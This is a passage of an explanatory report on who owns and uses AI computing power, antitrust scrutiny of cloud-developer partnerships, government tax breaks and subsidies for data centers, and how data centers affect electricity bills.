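| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

The figure of 16 million assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running and the five developers used about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that their combined share was probably below half. Much of the rest goes to the systems that choose what people see on Instagram, YouTube and similar services. It also goes to smaller AI developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and AI for images, biology and robotics.

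The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the gigawatts into chips using the mix of GPUs that Nvidia was selling at the time. A second method, in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), starts from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and gives almost the same result, 1.64 million H100e.

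The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. This is a rival's guess, and it fits poorly with reported spending. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but it reportedly spent only about 42 percent as much on compute. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain part of the gap. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the widest because Epoch AI had to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier models and other uses.

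### Why owning and using are different

OpenAI was probably the largest user of AI compute at the end of 2025, but it does not appear on the list of owners. Google owned three times as much compute as OpenAI used, though its AI lab may have had less than OpenAI. Use is the better guide to which company can train the largest model, while ownership matters more for who can rent compute next year and at what price.

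A compute owner has the most power over new capacity and expiring contracts. Once Amazon has signed a multi-year contract with Anthropic, it cannot simply give Anthropic's chips to its own model developers, so the customer controls the compute in practice until the contract ends. A lease that the owner can cancel at short notice, like Anthropic's at Colossus 1, gives the customer much less control.

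Use may also become more concentrated than ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of running compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start at 20 percent and grow a third faster than the world total each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. This is not a forecast, since the two companies would need to find enormous sums to sustain that growth. But two buyers with most of the demand would have strong bargaining power over Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and the present worry about powerful suppliers would seem out of date.

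### How an owner could harm competition

Most concerns begin with access to AI chips, which are scarce. Cloud companies decide which customers get them first, and a cloud company that also sells its own AI models has a reason to serve its own developers before outside ones. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, told Network World that when the hyperscalers are "essentially the only game in town", it is hard to ignore their influence over prices, terms and availability. An unnamed cloud company told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the quality of AI models was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". If that is right, a cloud company that withholds compute from a rival directly limits how good the rival's models can be.

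Exclusive contracts can make the problem worse. If a developer may buy from only one cloud, that cloud can set the price and control how fast the developer grows. Microsoft had this position with OpenAI until January 2025. Exclusivity also helped OpenAI, because it gave a small laboratory a supplier willing to build for it years before anyone else would have.

Investment ties the two companies more closely. When a cloud company owns part of a developer, it profits from that developer's success and has less reason to help the developer's competitors. It may also require the developer to spend much of the investment on its own cloud. A smaller cloud that cannot invest billions of dollars may lose the developer as a customer even if its servers are cheaper. The main reason to doubt that cloud companies will favor one developer over others is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each invested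 in Anthropic, and a company with stakes in several developers gains less by withholding computing power from one of them.

Finally, a customer may find it expensive to leave a provider. It may have a contract to keep spending, as Anthropic does with its promise to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Engineers also have to rewrite and test software when they move it to a different kind of chip. Anthropic already uses chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so the largest developers can clearly manage this work, but it is probably much harder for a startup with ten engineers.

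### What American authorities and courts have done

The FTC examined these concerns in a study of three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. In January 2024 it ordered the five companies to hand over documents, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. It published the staff's findings on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration (FTC, 2025).

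The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes contract terms that the companies had not made public. The cloud companies received equity and rights to a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, exclusivity, consultation rights and a say in the developers' decisions. The developers got cheaper compute. FTC staff called the requirement to spend the investment on the investor's cloud "circular spending" and noted that it reduces the investor's potential loss.

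The staff also raised the concern that cloud companies can see confidential information about their partners' models, finances, customers and future chip needs. Since the cloud companies also build competing models, they could use what they learn. The staff described this and the other risks as "areas to watch" and did not find that anyone had broken the law. Their information from the companies ended in September 2024, before Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, so the study describes the original deals better than the current ones. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025) called the significance of the FTC's work under the Trump administration uncertain.

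The Sherman Act prohibits monopolization and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Clayton Act prohibits buying even a minority stake in another company if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. Neither law makes it illegal to own a great deal of compute. US courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of its market, and Google has a quarter of the world's AI compute. Exclusive contracts between a supplier and its rival are easier to challenge.

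In October 2025, a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft. In *Bryant et al. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), they claimed that Microsoft had used a secret agreement to control the supply of compute to OpenAI, its own competitor. They argued that the shortage limited what OpenAI could offer and kept ChatGPT's prices high, at 100 to 200 times competitors' prices per token (a fragment of text, the unit in which developers measure AI output) during a price war in February 2025. They sought damages going back to ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and an order to stop Microsoft from bringing the restrictions back. According to PYMNTS, the plaintiffs said Microsoft's control loosened in June 2025, when OpenAI began buying compute from Google.

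At the April 2026 hearing, Microsoft replied that the subscribers' injury was indirect and speculative and asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration (Miller, 2026). In September, the judge refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim (Dreid, 2026).

Suits like this one face a serious obstacle because the subscribers are indirect purchasers. Under federal antitrust law, usually only customers who bought directly from the wrongdoer can recover damages, and the subscribers paid OpenAI, not Microsoft. OpenAI had the most obvious complaint, but it renegotiated its contract instead of suing. The standard ChatGPT subscription still cost $20 a month at the end of 2025, after OpenAI had gained other suppliers. This is only weak evidence that Microsoft's restrictions had not inflated the price, because fast-growing demand could also have kept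 it from falling. The judge dismissed the suit based on the complaint, without weighing evidence, so the ruling leaves open whether the exclusivity raised prices.

Amazon won a similar early victory in December 2025. Subspace Omega, a defunct technology firm, had accused AWS of trying to monopolize cloud computing. Judge Tana Lin found that Subspace had not adequately alleged a "dangerous probability" that AWS would succeed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Rival Over Cloud-Computing Monopolization Claims* (2025). She allowed the firm to amend its complaint. Such a claim is difficult for any plaintiff because AWS has two rivals of comparable size, whatever its hold over particular customers.

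### The United Kingdom and the European Union

European regulators can set rules for a powerful company in advance, without first proving that it broke the law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an inquiry into cloud services in July 2025. It found that competition was not working well, that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of UK customers' spending, and that very few customers switched. It blamed technical barriers, the fees cloud providers charge for moving data out, and Microsoft's terms for licensing its software for use on rival clouds. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", a designation that lets the regulator impose specific rules of conduct.

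The CMA had less success with investments in AI developers. In March 2025 it decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It said Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. A cloud company can therefore become a developer's main supplier and a large shareholder without a merger review, at least if its influence does not grow into control.

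In November 2025, the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that sets obligations for the largest digital platforms. Neither service met the law's automatic thresholds, which are based partly on user numbers and suit app stores and social networks better than business services. The Commission planned to complete these two investigations in about a year, and it opened a third into whether the law's existing obligations work for cloud computing. A separate EU law, the Data Act, is due to ban charges for switching between cloud providers from January 2027.

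These measures concern cloud computing in general and would only partly help AI developers. Free data transfers make it easier to leave a cloud, but a customer still needs another cloud with chips to spare. Rules on Microsoft's software licenses matter to a bank that runs Windows servers, but hardly affect a company training a language model on GPUs. The Data Act applies to every cloud provider, including Google. But the proposed British designations and the EU's gatekeeper investigations cover only Amazon and Microsoft, because they lead in ordinary cloud services. Google is left out because it ranks third in cloud services, even though it owns the most AI compute.

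Competition law also has limits that no change in enforcement would remove. In *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future*, Krishnamurthy argues that antitrust can help keep today's technology giants from quietly steering AI, but that questions about the environment, national security and work are outside its scope.

### Signs of rivalry

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, Barnett (2026) objects that authorities in the United States, the EU and the UK have investigated a young market before anyone could identify significant harm to competition.

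The best evidence on this side is that these companies are expanding supply, whereas a group with real power over a market would be expected to hold it back to keep prices up. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

New suppliers have also appeared. CoreWeave grew from 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 to about half a million two years later. SpaceX became a major supplier within months, and Anthropic is paying it $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on all its cloud computing in 2025. Nvidia invests in neoclouds so that a few hyperscalers do not become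 its only important customers. In the quarter to January 2026, its sales to everyone else grew faster than its sales to the top five.

These newcomers are less independent than they seem. Nvidia finances some of them and decides how many chips they get. SpaceX also develops AI, so Anthropic has escaped dependence on one set of rivals partly by renting compute from another rival. The five hyperscalers' share of all compute rose during the two years in which CoreWeave grew tenfold.

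The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, and chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. But prices per GPU-hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI caused much of the increase by buying so much capacity, and it finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

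A shortage of this kind would raise prices even in a perfectly competitive market, so the increase does not prove that the cloud companies are abusing their position. It does make access a more urgent question, because someone has to decide who goes without. Stronger evidence of abuse would be that the cloud companies' own AI teams got chips while paying customers of the same size waited. Public prices would not show this, so an authority would need the companies' internal allocation records, which the FTC could demand with the same power it used in 2024.

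## What help do governments give the companies?

The US government helps data centers mainly by taxing them less. The largest federal tax break is open to any business that buys equipment, but few businesses buy as much of it as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Most states add their own exemptions, many of them written for data centers. Governments require little in return for their help, which also includes faster permits, tariff exemptions and, for some chipmakers and power companies, loans or public investment.

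### Faster federal permits

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for data centers. The White House released its AI Action Plan the same day. The order turned several of the plan's policy recommendations into instructions to federal agencies.

Any AI data center that adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand counts as a "Qualifying Project", according to the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Power lines, gas turbines and chip factories can qualify too, for example if the sponsor commits at least $500 million.

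Much of the order concerns the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. Agencies can exclude types of action that normally do little harm from detailed study, and the order told them to find or create such exclusions for Qualifying Projects. Federal loans and grants are also exempt from review if the agency has little control over how the developer uses the money. The order presumes little control when the aid is less than half of a project's cost, so a $14 billion loan toward a $30 billion data center would normally need no environmental study.

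Some projects also get a published review schedule on a federal website, which makes delays visible. The Environmental Protection Agency has to help by changing its air, water and waste rules, and the Army had to consider a standard permit for building in wetlands and rivers.

The order has no requirements on jobs, electricity prices or the disclosure of energy and water use. It also revoked an order President Biden had signed six months earlier, under which developers on federal sites were expected to bring new clean power.

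Crews had started work on all six of the companies' flagship sites before the July 2025 order, so it cannot be the reason those sites exist. A data center on private land may not need any major federal decision, and state agencies issue most air permits. The order probably matters more for transmission lines, for sites with wetlands and for federal land, where officials are reviewing at least 12 data center proposals.

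### Writing off servers at once

A company pays 21 percent federal tax on its profit after subtracting the cost of its equipment. Normally it spreads the cost of servers over about five years. Immediate expensing, also called 100 percent bonus depreciation, lets it subtract the whole cost in the first year. Congress introduced this temporarily in 2017. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 made it permanent for qualified property acquired after January 19, 2025, according to Money Talks News' *Your Tax Rate Is Higher Than Amazon’s*.

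A company that buys $100 of servers saves $21 in tax by deducting their cost. Faster deductions don't change that total, but the company gains by getting the money sooner. The table assumes equal deductions over five years and a discount rate of 7 percent, which makes $1.07 next year worth $1 today.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax saved, cost spread over five years | $4.20 | $4.20 | $4.20 | $4.20 | $4.20 | $21.00 |
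| Value of that saving today | $4.20 | $3.93 | $3.67 | $3.43 | $3.20 | $18.43 |
| Tax saved, immediate expensing | $21.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $21.00 |

At a discount rate of 7 percent, the gain is $21.00 minus $18.43, or $2.57 for every $100 of servers. It would be $1.55 at 4 percent and $3.49 at 10 percent. The tax code's normal schedule puts more of the deductions in the early years than this example does, which cuts the gain at 7 percent to about $2.30.

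In the first year, the company's tax bill is $16.80 lower than it would have been. The company will pay most of that later, and only about 15 percent is a lasting gain. Headlines about a single year's tax bill therefore make expensing look much more generous than it is.

However, a company that keeps buying servers can keep postponing tax. If it buys $100 of servers every year, it will have postponed $42 of tax by the fourth year, and it won't have to start paying that back until it cuts its spending. In effect, the government has given it an interest-free loan with no fixed end date. The loan grows as long as capital spending grows, and capital spending has grown every year of the AI boom.

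Only a company with taxable profits can use the deduction immediately. OpenAI, which is unprofitable, benefits only if its suppliers pass on some of their savings.

Borrowing makes the tax treatment more generous, because a company can also deduct the interest it pays. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that this encourages companies to build data centers with debt and adds to financial risk. Thomas Brosy and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center estimate that investment in computer equipment faces an effective tax rate of minus 46 percent (cited in Pomerleau 2026, *What a Negative 46 Percent Tax Rate Means (And Does Not Mean)*). The rate compares the return on an investment before and after tax, and does not mean that the government pays 46 percent of the price of a server. A project that earned 5 percent before tax would earn 7.3 percent after it.

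### The $70 billion estimate

In September 2026, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that campaigns against corporate tax breaks, estimated that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had received about $70 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Common Dreams' *Trump Pushes AI Data Centers on Public Land* (2026) reported the figure, and ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance* gives a breakdown for four of the five companies. ITEP calculates each company's tax breaks by subtracting the federal income tax it paid from 21 percent of its US profit.

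| 2025, in billions of dollars | Alphabet | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US profit | 144.4 | 100.9 | 89.0 | 79.4 | 413.7 |
| Federal tax rate paid | 7.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% | |
| Tax below the 21% rate | 19.0 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 13.9 | 69.1 |
| *Breaks ITEP lists:* | | | | | |
| Faster deductions for equipment | 3.3 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 26.7 |
| Faster deductions for research | over 1 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 12.6 | over 19 |
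| Research credit | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 9.9 |
| Stock options | 2.6 | not listed | 2.6 | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| Deduction for foreign sales | 3.9 | not listed | not listed | not listed | 3.9 |

Alphabet's research figure comes from ITEP's *Bigger Corporations, Bigger Tax Breaks*. The four companies' total is $69.1 billion, so the September estimate is very likely the same calculation with Oracle added. It therefore includes every federal tax break the companies used, whether or not it related to AI. Equipment deductions, the tax break most closely related to data centers, make up well under half of the total.

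Meta's listed breaks add up to $25.7 billion, almost twice the amount by which its tax fell short of 21 percent. Other items must have raised its bill, probably including the federal minimum tax on large companies. The lower rows therefore indicate which breaks matter, but not their exact shares of the total.

The usual objection to the $70 billion figure is that the companies will pay much of that tax later. About two thirds of the tax breaks in the table are faster deductions for equipment and research. Some of the research saving is probably one-time, because the 2025 law let companies deduct costs left over from earlier years. If 15 percent of the saving lasts, as in the worked example, the $26.7 billion for equipment is worth around $4 billion in the long run.

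The objection is correct about the companies' long-term gain, but the Treasury still has less money now. Corporate tax payments are down 25 percent this year, or $96 billion, after falling 15 percent last year (Faler, 2026, *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*). Microsoft's current tax bill fell from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion in a year. AI is only part of the explanation. Many companies have finished paying a one-time 2017 charge on overseas profits, and the government has refunded tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. The Treasury also loosened the minimum tax, a change that Meta told investors had saved it billions.

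Tax credits are more valuable than faster deductions because a company never pays them back. In September, the New York Times reported that Meta was claiming the research credit for data center equipment. ITEP's *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* argues that Congress meant the credit for experiments, not for equipment a company needs to do business. A bipartisan group of lawmakers has asked the Treasury secretary for an explanation. If the tax authorities accept the claim, the credit could be worth more to Meta per server than deducting the full cost immediately.

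### Would the companies have built anyway?

Matthew Gardner, who wrote ITEP's September analysis, calls the tax breaks a windfall for investments the companies would have made anyway. He told Faler that the idea that tax law is driving the boom "doesn't pass the laugh test".

Microsoft's response to higher component prices supports his view. The increase added about 15 percent to the company's spending forecast in April, and it kept buying. A company that could absorb that increase is unlikely to have changed its plans because of a tax gain of about 2.6 percent. Chips and power are also in short supply, and a tax break for chip buyers does not increase output at a factory that already sells every chip it can make.

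The case for expensing is stronger for businesses in general. Spreading deductions over years makes investment look less profitable than it is, and many economists favor expensing because it removes that bias. Congress did not design it for AI. The harder question is whether to exclude one industry from a general rule because that industry would invest regardless. A U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would end bonus depreciation for AI data centers and require operators to report their electricity and water use.

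### State and local exemptions

Most states charge sales tax on equipment, and most of them waive it for data centers. Pennsylvania's rate is 6 percent, so the exemption saves a company $6 on $100 of servers. Because the company would have deducted that $6 from its federal taxable profit, its net gain is $4.74. A state exemption can therefore be worth almost twice as much as federal expensing, and the company never has to pay it back.

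A gigawatt of servers costs about $30 billion, so an exemption from a 6 percent tax on them is worth $1.8 billion before federal tax. The company will need the exemption again each time it replaces the servers.

Forty states subsidize data centers, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group focused on programs for low-income people. Some cut property taxes, income taxes or utility rates. Ten states each lose more than $100 million a year, and Texas and Virginia each lose over $1 billion. At least 14 states do not disclose the cost, so nobody can calculate a reliable national total. Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025) puts the ten largest state losses at about $3.1 billion a year combined.

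That total is already out of date. Virginia alone gave up $1.6 billion in the year to June 2025, more than double the year before, according to The Register (2026). A company qualifies there by investing $150 million and creating 50 jobs, a low bar for sites that now cost tens of billions. Greg LeRoy of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, says every state that has studied the return on its data center subsidies found it sharply negative. Virginia's government disagrees, citing a study by the legislature's audit commission that found data centers support 74,000 jobs and add $9.1 billion to the state's economy.

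These figures do not contradict each other. The audit commission counted everything that data centers bring to Virginia, but the effect of a subsidy includes only the data centers that would have gone elsewhere without it. A state exemption can plausibly change where a company builds, because the exemption is large and a neighboring state may have similar land and power. But when most states offer the same exemption, much of the advantage cancels out and the companies keep the savings.

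Michel (2026) gives a different defense in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*. He argues that a sales tax should fall on consumers, so a general exemption for business purchases corrects a flaw in the tax and is not a subsidy. This is a good argument for exempting every business, but a weaker one for exempting data centers while taxing a bakery that buys an oven.

Some states now want more in return for tax breaks. In Pennsylvania, where Amazon has pledged $20 billion of data centers, officials expect the tax exemption to cost close to $2 billion by 2031. In June 2026 each chamber of the legislature passed a bill to repeal it, but neither bill reached Governor Josh Shapiro, according to Truthout's *A Lucrative Tax Break Is Fueling Pennsylvania’s Amazon Data Center Boom*. In August, Shapiro ordered companies claiming the exemption to sign a binding agreement to meet environmental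 and community standards.

Most states with data center tax incentives considered cutting them in 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Incentives & Investment Strategies*. AM 570 The Answer's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks* reports that Microsoft turned down property tax breaks in St. Joseph County, Indiana, where Amazon has its New Carlisle campus, and said it would not seek local tax breaks elsewhere. This is some evidence that Microsoft does not need local breaks to build, though developers could still claim them on its behalf because it leases many of its buildings.

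### Louisiana's package for Hyperion

In 2024, Louisiana passed a law exempting large data centers from state and local sales tax on their equipment. A company qualifies by investing at least $200 million and creating at least 50 permanent jobs. The exemption lasts 20 years and can be extended by 10. In December 2024, Meta chose the state for its Hyperion site and promised 500 permanent jobs, with as many as 5,000 construction workers at the peak. The state also expected Meta to use a program that refunds part of a company's payroll costs.

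Hyperion's servers would use about 1,430 of the 1,632 megawatts of IT power planned for the site. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, the computing hardware would cost about $43 billion. Louisiana's state sales tax is 5 percent, so exempting the first set of equipment would save Meta about $2.1 billion, or $4.3 million for each permanent job. Exemptions from local sales tax and on replacement servers would add to the savings.

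Hyperion's hardware would cost more than 200 times the minimum investment the law requires, but Meta promised only ten times the minimum number of jobs. Data centers need expensive machines and few workers, so a tax break that grows with the cost of equipment will always cost a lot per job. The workers' taxes could not make up for the lost revenue. If all 500 earned $100,000 a year, Louisiana's 3 percent income tax would bring in at most $1.5 million a year.

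Whether the exemption cost Louisiana $2.1 billion depends on whether Meta would have built there without it. If Meta would have gone to another state, Louisiana would have collected no tax on the servers, and it now gains the jobs, the construction work and whatever other taxes the site pays. The exemption is a bad deal if Meta would have come anyway for the land and the new gas plants that the local utility agreed to build. Meta has good reason not to tell the state whether it would have come anyway.

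### Tariffs on chips and servers

Tariffs could add far more to the cost of a data center than expensing removes, because most of the equipment is imported. In April 2025, the Trump administration exempted computers, servers and many chips from its new tariffs. The Supreme Court later struck down those tariffs. In January 2026, Trump used a different law to impose a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips, but exempted chips for use in US data centers.

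The tariff exemption helps whoever imports the hardware, including server makers and cloud companies. Its only condition is that the chips stay in the United States. A 25 percent tariff on all the computing hardware in a gigawatt of data center capacity would cost up to $7.5 billion. It is doubtful whether the exemption should count as a subsidy, since it removes a cost that the government created. Still, a manufacturer that pays tariffs on its imported machines is at a disadvantage to a data center that does not.

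### Loans, guarantees and the backstop dispute

The July 2025 order told the Commerce Department to start a program of financial support, which could include loans, loan guarantees and grants, for Qualifying Projects. The clearest federal support so far has gone to the companies' suppliers. In November 2025, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation Energy to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years. The government also owns part of two chipmakers, Intel and Wolfspeed.

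A federal loan guarantee protects lenders from losses, so they charge less interest. Taxpayers take on the risk, while shareholders keep the profit if the project succeeds.

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the chips OpenAI needed. After an immediate uproar, Friar wrote that evening that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had made her point unclear. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the United States had at least five major AI developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed guarantees for chip factories.

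Reporters then pointed to a letter that OpenAI had sent the White House on October 27. It asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, server makers and parts for the electricity grid, and to provide loans and guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. Altman's denial is consistent with the letter, since a tax credit is not a guarantee, but the credit would have been the larger subsidy.

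The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 created the credit, which covers 35 percent of the cost of chip plants and their equipment, up from 25 percent before the 2025 tax law. A company that owes too little tax to use the credit can take it in cash, which would suit OpenAI much better than a deduction. The next table shows what each form of help is worth to a profitable company on $100 of servers, after federal income tax.

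| Form of help | Value per $100 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate expensing | $2.57 | permanent since 2025 |
| State sales tax exemption at 6% | $4.74 | most states, with several reconsidering |
| Exemption from a 25% tariff | up to $19.75 | granted for US data centers in January 2026 |
| 35% credit, if it covered servers | $27.65 | OpenAI's request |

Granting the request might have cost the Treasury more than $10 billion for each gigawatt. Congress has so far left data centers out of the credit, which will not cover projects that begin construction after December 31, 2026. In August, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee supported an extension, according to the Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*. Industry groups also want Congress to expand the credit, possibly in a year-end tax package. Cato, which opposes the credit, estimates that a permanent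 version would cost between $125 billion and $325 billion over ten years. Intel has received two thirds of the credits that companies have disclosed.

In 2026 Nvidia, not the government, guaranteed much of OpenAI's lease in southern Ohio, which moves the risk to Nvidia's shareholders. Sacks's promise of no bailout is only a statement of policy, and a future government facing a wave of defaults might decide differently. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* compares the boom to the housing bubble, whose risks policymakers mostly failed to see. Lenders who expect a government rescue will charge less for risky loans, so even an unspoken guarantee can encourage too much building.

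### Arguments for and against

Supporters of public help say data centers create growth and jobs, but Paul Krugman argues in The National Memo's *One More Reason Why Americans Hate Oligarchs' AI* that companies have never spent so much to create so few jobs. Employment in the category that includes data centers has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, and construction accounts for only about a third of a data center's cost. In reply, Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* points to the number of construction jobs and to wider gains for the economy and consumers.

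Both writers are describing the whole boom. Only the growth that public help caused counts as a benefit of that help, and for the largest companies that share is probably small. The benefits may also reach the Treasury slowly. American corporate profits grew by 30 percent in a year while taxes on them collapsed, according to *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* in the Hindustan Times. About three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor, so if AI moves income from workers to companies, the government could run short of money even as the economy grows.

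Governments also have a security reason to help, separate from jobs. They want the most capable AI systems on their own soil, where their laws apply and rivals cannot cut off access. Companies earn nothing from this security benefit, so they may build too little or build abroad. The July 2025 order relies on this reasoning when it calls for widening the American lead in technologies essential to national security. Rivalry with China makes the argument more urgent, because the country with more compute can train and run more powerful models.

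The national security argument is sound in principle, but it does not justify most of the present help. For example, a sales tax exemption that moves a data center from Ohio to Indiana does nothing for national security. Chinese companies held only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the American companies were short of chips and power, which government cash cannot quickly provide. Help with transmission lines and power plants addresses a real shortage. Support for chip factories partly does too, since Taiwan makes most advanced chips and a war there could stop deliveries.

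A government that paid for security would be expected to ask for it, for example by requiring protection against theft of AI models or guaranteed access to compute in an emergency. The permitting order and immediate expensing require neither. States could easily add other conditions to their tax exemptions. Bloomberg Government's *AI Boom Should Prompt States to Rein in Data Center Tax Losses* suggests requiring cooling systems that use little water and batteries that can support the grid. AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* proposes barring data centers from state and local tax breaks altogether.

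Governments have more bargaining power than the terms they now give the companies suggest. *Facing Pushback on Data Centers, Tech Giants are Promising Hosts More Money* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, the largest technology companies promised to take fewer public subsidies and give more money to host communities. The companies made this offer without any change in the law, because local consent had become harder to get than a tax break.

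## Who pays for the electricity?

Tax breaks cost people money as taxpayers, and data centers can also cost them money as ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay a utility's regulated electricity prices. In March 2026 the largest technology companies promised to prevent this, and on December 3 President Trump signed a law that requires data centers to cover the costs they add. Regulators still have to work out which costs data centers add.

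### How a data center changes other customers' bills

A utility builds power lines, substations and often power plants, and recovers the money over decades through rates that a state commission approves. The rates include interest and a profit for the utility's investors. If a data center needs a new substation and the commission spreads the cost over all customers, households pay for equipment they did not need. But the data center also pays part of the cost of the existing network, which pushes other customers' rates down.

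An example with invented round numbers shows both effects. A utility's network costs $1 billion a year, and its customers need 4,000 megawatts at the busiest hour. The utility divides shared costs in proportion to peak demand. A million households account for half of that demand, so each pays $500 a year toward the network. A data center then asks for 1,000 megawatts, which requires a $500 million grid upgrade. The utility pays this off with interest, at $50 million a year for 20 years. The last column of the table adds a $3 billion power plant, at $300 million a year.

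| Yearly cost per household (invented figures) | Grid upgrade only | Upgrade and power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $500 | $500 |
| All customers share the new costs | $420 | $540 |
| The data center pays all the new costs | $400 | $400 |
| The data center leaves and pays nothing more | $525 | $675 |

When all customers share the upgrade, households save $80 a year, because a network that costs $1.05 billion now serves 5,000 megawatts instead of 4,000. They would save another $20 if the data center paid for the whole upgrade. One side can therefore truthfully claim that the data center lowered bills while the other claims that households are subsidizing it. If customers also share the cost of the power plant, each household's bill rises by $40. In this example, households break even when the new equipment costs $2.5 billion.

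The bottom row shows the worst outcome for households. If the data center leaves after five years, the utility still owes about $435 million on the upgrade alone. The utility is also left with debt if it builds first and the customer never arrives. Regulators call these stranded costs, and the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) examines how other states handle them. The risk is considerable because companies have announced far more capacity than they have built.

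In some regions, bills can rise even if the local utility builds nothing. PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market in 13 states and Washington, D.C., from New Jersey to Illinois. It holds capacity auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. When forecast demand rises faster than the supply of plants, the auction price goes up for every buyer, including those whose demand has not changed.

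The price of generating capacity in PJM, the mid-Atlantic power market, was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024. It rose to $269.92 the next year, then to $329.17 and $333.44, and reached the price cap of $325 for 2028/29, according to Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026). The annual cost of that capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion.

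The latest auction bought about 149,000 megawatts, so each $1 increase in the price per megawatt-day costs buyers $54 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt data center pays less than 1 percent of that increase. It can therefore pay the same price as everyone else and still make other customers' electricity much more expensive.

### What has happened to bills so far

The national evidence that data centers have raised household electricity rates is weak. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, found that average US residential rates broadly tracked inflation over five years, and that rates rose less than average in 34 of 48 states. Wildfire spending caused the largest rises in California, and volatile wholesale prices caused those in the Northeast. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities that profit from building for data centers, commissioned the study.

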